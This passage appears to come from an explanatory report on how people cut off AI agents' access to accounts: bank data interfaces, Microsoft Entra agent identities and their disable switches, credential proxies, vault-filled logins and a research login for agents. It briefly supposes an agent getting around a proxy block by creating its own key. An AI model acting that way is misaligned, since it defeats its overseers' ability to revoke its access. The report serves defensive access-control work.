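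- **Poor service.** The interface must be at least as available and as fast as the bank's own website or app, and the bank has to publish quarterly figures for both.
- **Extra steps.** A bank may not make the customer type in her account number by hand, or prove her identity more often than she would when using the bank directly.
- **Price.** Companies can get the regulated data without a contract and so without a charge. Banks may seek payment for "premium" services beyond that, such as scheduling future payments of varying amounts.

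The text lists lack of consent among the grounds on which a bank may block a company, but it doesn't allow the bank to check consent. In practice, the bank would have to rely on a customer's complaint, a withdrawal on the dashboard or signs of fraud. That is probably enough to deal with a stolen token once somebody reports it, but abuse of old permissions could continue unnoticed for a long time.

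The main dispute in the United States is over what banks may charge for data access. The 2024 rule generally prohibited them from charging for the access it required. According to Mondaq, banks replied that the law doesn't forbid them from recovering reasonable costs and that secure interfaces are expensive to maintain. PYMNTS reported in August that the CFPB was moving ahead with lifting the prohibition (*CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, 2026). Experts quoted that month in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on how the rule structures the fees.

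It seems reasonable for a bank to recover the cost of its interface, but a bank that sets its own price could make a rival's app unprofitable without refusing it access. High fees might drive some apps back to using customers' passwords, because a bank can't bill a program it can't identify. Customers could then no longer remove one app at a time, which was a major reason for having tokens.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raised the same worry, because Amazon could have blocked Comet's assistant from its store if the assistant had identified itself. The EU's rules for payment apps are fairer, because a company that identifies itself gets a right of access that the bank can suspend only for stated reasons. However, the rules cover only authorised payment companies, and a regulator had to impose them.

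## Separate accounts, credential vaults and website logins for agents

EU banks will have to give authorised payment apps a separate means of access. Ruth's travel site has no such duty, and if it doesn't issue tokens to outside programs, her agent has to use the same web pages she does. She can still avoid sharing her session or password with it. The agent could have its own account, and she could give that account limited access to her data. A vault or an intermediary could hold her password or token and use it on the agent's behalf. Or the site could offer agents their own login, as a research prototype did in March 2026.

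### An account of the agent's own

The simplest case is a delegated mailbox, which people also use with human assistants. Ruth lets a second account open her mailbox, and the agent signs in to that account. When she removes the account from her list of delegates, her own password and sessions stay as they were. How soon the agent loses access depends on how often the mail service checks the list. The agent also keeps its account and anything it copied there, so someone has to close or empty that account. If the service lets delegates send mail in her name, the agent could still have forwarded her client's messages.

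A company can give an agent an identity in its staff directory. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's identity service, does this with up to three linked records:

- The agent identity is the record for one agent, and Entra issues tokens to it.
- The blueprint is the template from which a company or a vendor creates agent identities. Microsoft puts the credentials on the blueprint, not on each agent.
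- The agent's user account is optional. It gives the agent a mailbox and chat, and access to services that accept only users. According to Microsoft, it can't have a password or a passkey, and gets in only with a token issued to its agent identity.

Suppose Ruth's firm has set up her agent this way and named her as its sponsor, the person responsible for it. She can open her account page, select the agent and choose "Disable agent". According to Microsoft, users can then no longer reach the agent, and Entra stops issuing it tokens. This should also stop the agent's user account, which depends on those tokens. Ruth's own account is unaffected.

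Ruth can't re-enable the agent on her own. *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) records a change that requires a sponsor who has disabled an agent to have an owner or administrator enable it again. That seems right, because it lets a worried user stop the agent quickly and keeps them from restarting it out of habit the next morning.

Disabling the agent stops it from getting new tokens, but a token it already has may keep working until it expires. Microsoft is previewing a faster method, in which disabling a service principal ends its tokens at once. According to *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities (preview)*, the method works only with Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and with companies' own applications whose developers have opted in. An agent identity is a service principal, so it might qualify, but the firm should test this before it has to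 revoke an agent's access.

### Switches of different widths

Administrators have several other switches, which Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* and its documentation on deleting agents describe.

| Switch | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one agent identity | New tokens for that agent | Its existing tokens, and the blueprint |
| Disable the blueprint | New tokens for every agent made from it | Existing tokens |
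| Block all agent identities by policy | New tokens for every agent that uses its own identity | Agents that act on behalf of a signed-in user |
| Block users from signing in to agents | Agents that act on users' behalf | Agents that use their own identity |
| Delete the blueprint | The blueprint, then its agents after a background clean-up | The agents' records, for hours or days |

The third switch can mislead an administrator in a hurry. Microsoft says agents most commonly act on behalf of a signed-in user, with that user's identity and permissions. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, policies aimed at agent identities don't cover such requests, because the user is the subject of the token. A company could therefore block "all agent identities" and leave many of its agents running. The fourth switch would stop those agents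 and let Ruth keep using her mailbox, but it would also stop her colleagues' agents.

Disabling one agent may not be enough if an intruder has the blueprint's credentials, because Microsoft automatically lets each blueprint create up to 250 agent identities. Administrators can't withdraw that permission, so they have to disable the blueprint or remove it from their directory. If a vendor's blueprint serves several companies, disabling it everywhere can also break the other companies' agents.

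An agent's account may also have more access than anyone meant to give it. Many companies have groups that the directory fills automatically, such as one for all staff. The blog post *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) reports a test in which an ordinary rule for "all member users" matched an agent's account. An agent added this way could read whatever the company shares with the group. The post gives an extra condition that keeps agents out.

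Deleting a blueprint is the wrong way to revoke access in an emergency. The blueprint holds the agents' credentials, so deleting it probably stops the agents from getting new tokens, but the clean-up of their own records can lag by days. Administrators can restore deleted records for 30 days, but if they restore a blueprint after the clean-up, they also have to restore each agent separately. Microsoft recommends disabling instead when the aim is to investigate, because disabling leaves every record in place.

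Separate identities also help with the repairs, because Microsoft marks agent sign-ins in its logs. Ruth's firm can check whether the agent signed in with its own identity shortly before her client's messages went out.

### A separate account on the computer

An agent that works on Ruth's laptop can have a separate account there too. Microsoft (2025) announced that Windows 11 would give agents their own standard account, with the feature off by default. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes a preview in which the agent works in a separate Windows session alongside the user's. Windows Latest (2025) reports that access rules stop the agent's account from exceeding the permissions of the user who enabled it.

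If Ruth turns the feature off, she should be able to keep using her own account while the agent loses its workspace and its access to her files. Microsoft can also block agents more widely. Agents must carry a signature from a trusted source, and Microsoft says that signing can be "revoked and blocked". This would presumably stop one maker's agent on many computers at once, much as revoking an OAuth client cuts it off for all its users.

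Windows doesn't control the travel site, so if the agent signed in there as Ruth from its own workspace, removing the agent's Windows account leaves that session open. Ruth has to end it at the site.

### An intermediary that adds the credential to each request

An intermediary can hold a credential without exposing it to the agent. Infisical, a company that makes software for managing secrets, describes an open-source example in *How Agent Vault Works*. Agent Vault is a proxy server that sits between the agent and the APIs it calls. The agent sends a request with a placeholder, or nothing, in place of the token. The proxy then inserts the real token and forwards the request.

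Ruth or her firm can cut off the agent by setting the proxy to stop serving it. The real token stays valid, so her other programs keep working, and the agent keeps no copy of it. The cutoff can take effect at the agent's next request if the proxy checks permission each time and the agent cannot bypass the proxy.

Putting a proxy between the agents and the outside service would help the many organisations that run their agents on shared API keys. An administrator can stop one agent at the proxy without replacing the key, even though the service still receives the same key for every request. Administrators can also use the proxy's logs to identify which agent made a request, which they can't do from the service's logs.

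Several companies have built credential brokering for agents. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain, though Infisical has its own product to promote. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a common design in which the broker gives the agent a short-lived substitute credential. That substitute could still work for a few minutes after a revocation if nobody checks its status. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 30 September 2026.

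Zhou and Zhang describe a research system called SUDP that goes further. The user approves a description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches it. Ruth could approve a change to one flight, for example, and the agent would have no general access to her travel account for her to revoke later. She would have to approve each operation, though, and someone would have to describe each one precisely enough for the custodian to check for a match.

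An intermediary that holds many customers' credentials is also a tempting target for attackers. Drift held such credentials, and one intrusion exposed hundreds of its customers. The agent may also get around the proxy if its permissions let it create a new key at the service, because blocking the agent at the proxy doesn't cancel that key.

### A vault that fills in the login form

Most websites are designed for a person to sign in through a form and then browse. A password manager can fill in the form for the agent, but an intermediary that signs in and then gives the agent the browser also gives it the session.

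1Password, a password manager, can supply logins to Anthropic's Claude. When Claude needs to sign in, it describes what it wants to do, and 1Password shows the user a prompt with matching logins. The user can approve one, choose another or refuse. 1Password treats the agent's description as an unverified claim and releases only the chosen items, only to that agent session and only until it ends. According to Anthropic, 1Password fills in the login on the page itself, and Claude has no standing access to the rest of the vault. While Claude controls the browser, it can use only the logins and one-time codes the user has approved for the task.

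The session 1Password refers to is the agent's, not the travel site's. Suppose Ruth approves a login at 10:00 and changes her mind at 10:10. She can disconnect 1Password in Claude's desktop app so that Claude can't ask for the password again, but the browser will still be signed in to the travel site.

The user's next step depends on where the browser runs. If Claude is working in her own browser, she has to stop Claude's extension. An agent in a remote browser has its own session. 1Password offers this arrangement with Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents. 1Password sends the approved login through an encrypted channel to an extension in the remote browser, which enters it in the form.

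With the remote browser, the vault makes revocation much easier. Ruth refuses any new prompt, then ends the remote browser's session at the travel site. She doesn't have to change her password, because the agent can't sign in again without her approval. This advantage is lost if the agent has read the password from the page or has another way in, such as access to the mailbox that receives reset links.

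A vault doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has signed in. The travel site lets the remote browser do everything Ruth's laptop can, so the agent could still move her to a later flight. The approval prompt names only a login, and Ruth could approve a reasonable one without knowing that the agent will then make a bad change to her booking.

### A website with a login for agents

A website could avoid this problem by recognising agents itself. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a prototype in which agents sign in as agents and the user decides what each kind of agent may see.

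On the website, the user chooses which personal details, such as an email address, phone number or postal address, agents may read at each of three trust levels. A separate server called Auth issues the keys and limits how long they last. In the paper's example settings, a high-trust agent can work for two hours after its first access, a medium-trust agent for one hour and a low-trust agent for five minutes. Counting from the user's request, the final deadline is one day for a high-trust agent, 12 hours for a medium-trust agent and six hours for a low-trust agent.

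The login has six steps:

1. The user asks Auth for a key for an agent at a particular trust level, and gets back the key's identifier.
2. The user passes the identifier to the agent.
3. The agent asks Auth for the key. Auth checks that the agent belongs to the right group and issues the key to it once only.
4. The website's login page shows a random 32-digit number, which it uses for this login alone.
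5. The agent computes HMAC(*key*, *number*), a code that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. It sends the code and the key's identifier to the website.
6. The website gets the same key from Auth and does the same calculation. If the two codes match, it opens a session for the agent and sets the time limit for its trust level.

The agent never uses the person's password or session cookie, and the key doesn't pass through the login page. A copied code wouldn't work at the next login, because the number would be different. The website has a separate session for the agent, so ending that session wouldn't sign the user out.

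Kim and Kim tested the prototype with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, in five trials for each condition and trust level. Logins always succeeded with the right key and failed with a wrong one. The website let a low-trust agent read the email address but not the phone number. Auth refused every key request from an agent outside the right group, and any repeat request for the same key. The website ended every session when the session's time limit was reached.

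None of these tests involved a user who changed her mind early. If Ruth noticed a problem ten minutes into a high-trust session, the time limit alone would leave the agent with access for another 110 minutes. The website could presumably delete the session at her request, and a real version would need a button for this. A low-trust agent would lose access within five minutes anyway, faster than many of the OAuth revocations described earlier.

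The agents took a long time to sign in and fetch the permitted data, between 127 and 140 seconds on average. But requests that Auth refused took 99 seconds, even though those agents never got as far as the website, so the model's own work seems to account for most of the wait. Everything ran on one supercomputer, without delays from a network. Kim and Kim give a formula for adding them:

total time = measured time + 4*a* + 4*w* + (2 + *n*)*s*

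Here *a* is the delay between the agent and Auth, *w* the delay between the website and Auth, *s* the delay between the agent and the website, and *n* the number of personal details the agent retrieves. If each delay were 0.05 seconds (an invented figure) and the agent retrieved four details, the network would add 0.7 seconds. Speed is therefore a weak objection to this kind of login.

Kim and Kim's prototype also simulated a purchase. A high-trust agent took the user's address, phone number and card details from the website and entered them in an order form. The agent would still have the card number after its session expired, and anyone who got the number from the agent could use it elsewhere. It would be safer for the shop to charge a saved card without showing the agent the number.

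The code is public, but Kim and Kim have not yet formally proved that no sequence of requests can get around the rules. Adoption is a larger obstacle, because every shop, airline and mail service would have to build the login, connect it to a server like Auth and decide what an agent may do. In an earlier case study, the same researchers found that shopping sites had no standard way to delegate purchases to agents. Amazon's treatment of Comet suggests that some shops may not want one.

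### What separation costs

| Arrangement | Main cost | On ordinary web pages today |
|---|---|---|
| Second account or delegated mailbox | Another account to look after, and a site that supports sharing | Works where the site allows it |
| Agent identity in Microsoft Entra | Licences and an administrator's time | Mostly limited to services that accept Entra's tokens |
| Separate Windows account | Set-up on the computer | Works, but separates only what is on the computer |
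| Proxy that adds credentials | A server to run, with a store of secrets to protect | Meant for programming interfaces |
| Vault that fills in logins | An approval for each task | Works, but the browser keeps the session |
| Website login for agents | New software at every site | Research prototype |

For a company, licences are the most visible cost. Agent 365, Microsoft's package for managing agents, has a list price of $15 per user per month, or comes with a broader plan at $99. Microsoft says agents don't need their own Agent 365 licences. But an agent with a user account does need an ordinary Microsoft 365 licence for mail, calendars and files, according to a Microsoft project's notes. The mailbox is usually ready 10 to 15 minutes after someone assigns the licence, though it can take up to 24 hours. A firm might pay for these licences if an agent works all day, but they are hard to justify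 for a consultant who wants two flights a month rebooked.

A second account can't do everything Ruth's account can. The agent's account can't access the booking and loyalty points in her travel account unless the site lets her share them. Messages from the agent's mailbox come from the agent's address, which may confuse a client. If a site allows only one account per person, opening another for the agent could break its terms, and the site might close both. A second account wouldn't have helped at Amazon, since Amazon objects to the agent itself.

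People also find separation tiresome. In *Grok Bot*, a post on the support forum of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, manolito_nora complained that each agent had its own browser and needed its own sign-in to the same Google account, with a second proof of identity each time. Cursor replied that this wasn't intended and that one login should be available to every agent on the same computer. The complaint is reasonable, but if the agents share a session, their owner can't end one agent's access at Google without signing out the rest.

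### An agent on ordinary web pages

A Microsoft agent identity probably wouldn't let Ruth's agent use "Sign in with Microsoft" to log in to the travel site under its own name. According to Microsoft Tech Community, agents don't sign in interactively as people do. An agent identity that tries to start such a sign-in gets an error, according to the documentation change log.

If the travel site lets an assistant manage someone else's bookings from a separate account, Ruth should give her agent one. She could remove it without changing her own, and the site's records would show which of them changed the flight. Otherwise, her best option is a remote browser with a vault that requires her approval before each login. She can cut off the agent by refusing further logins and ending that browser's session.

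The user should check whether the site lists her sessions before she starts. If it doesn't, and it has no way to sign out other devices, she will have to rely on the remote browser's operator to delete the session, or change her password and hope that the site then ends the session.
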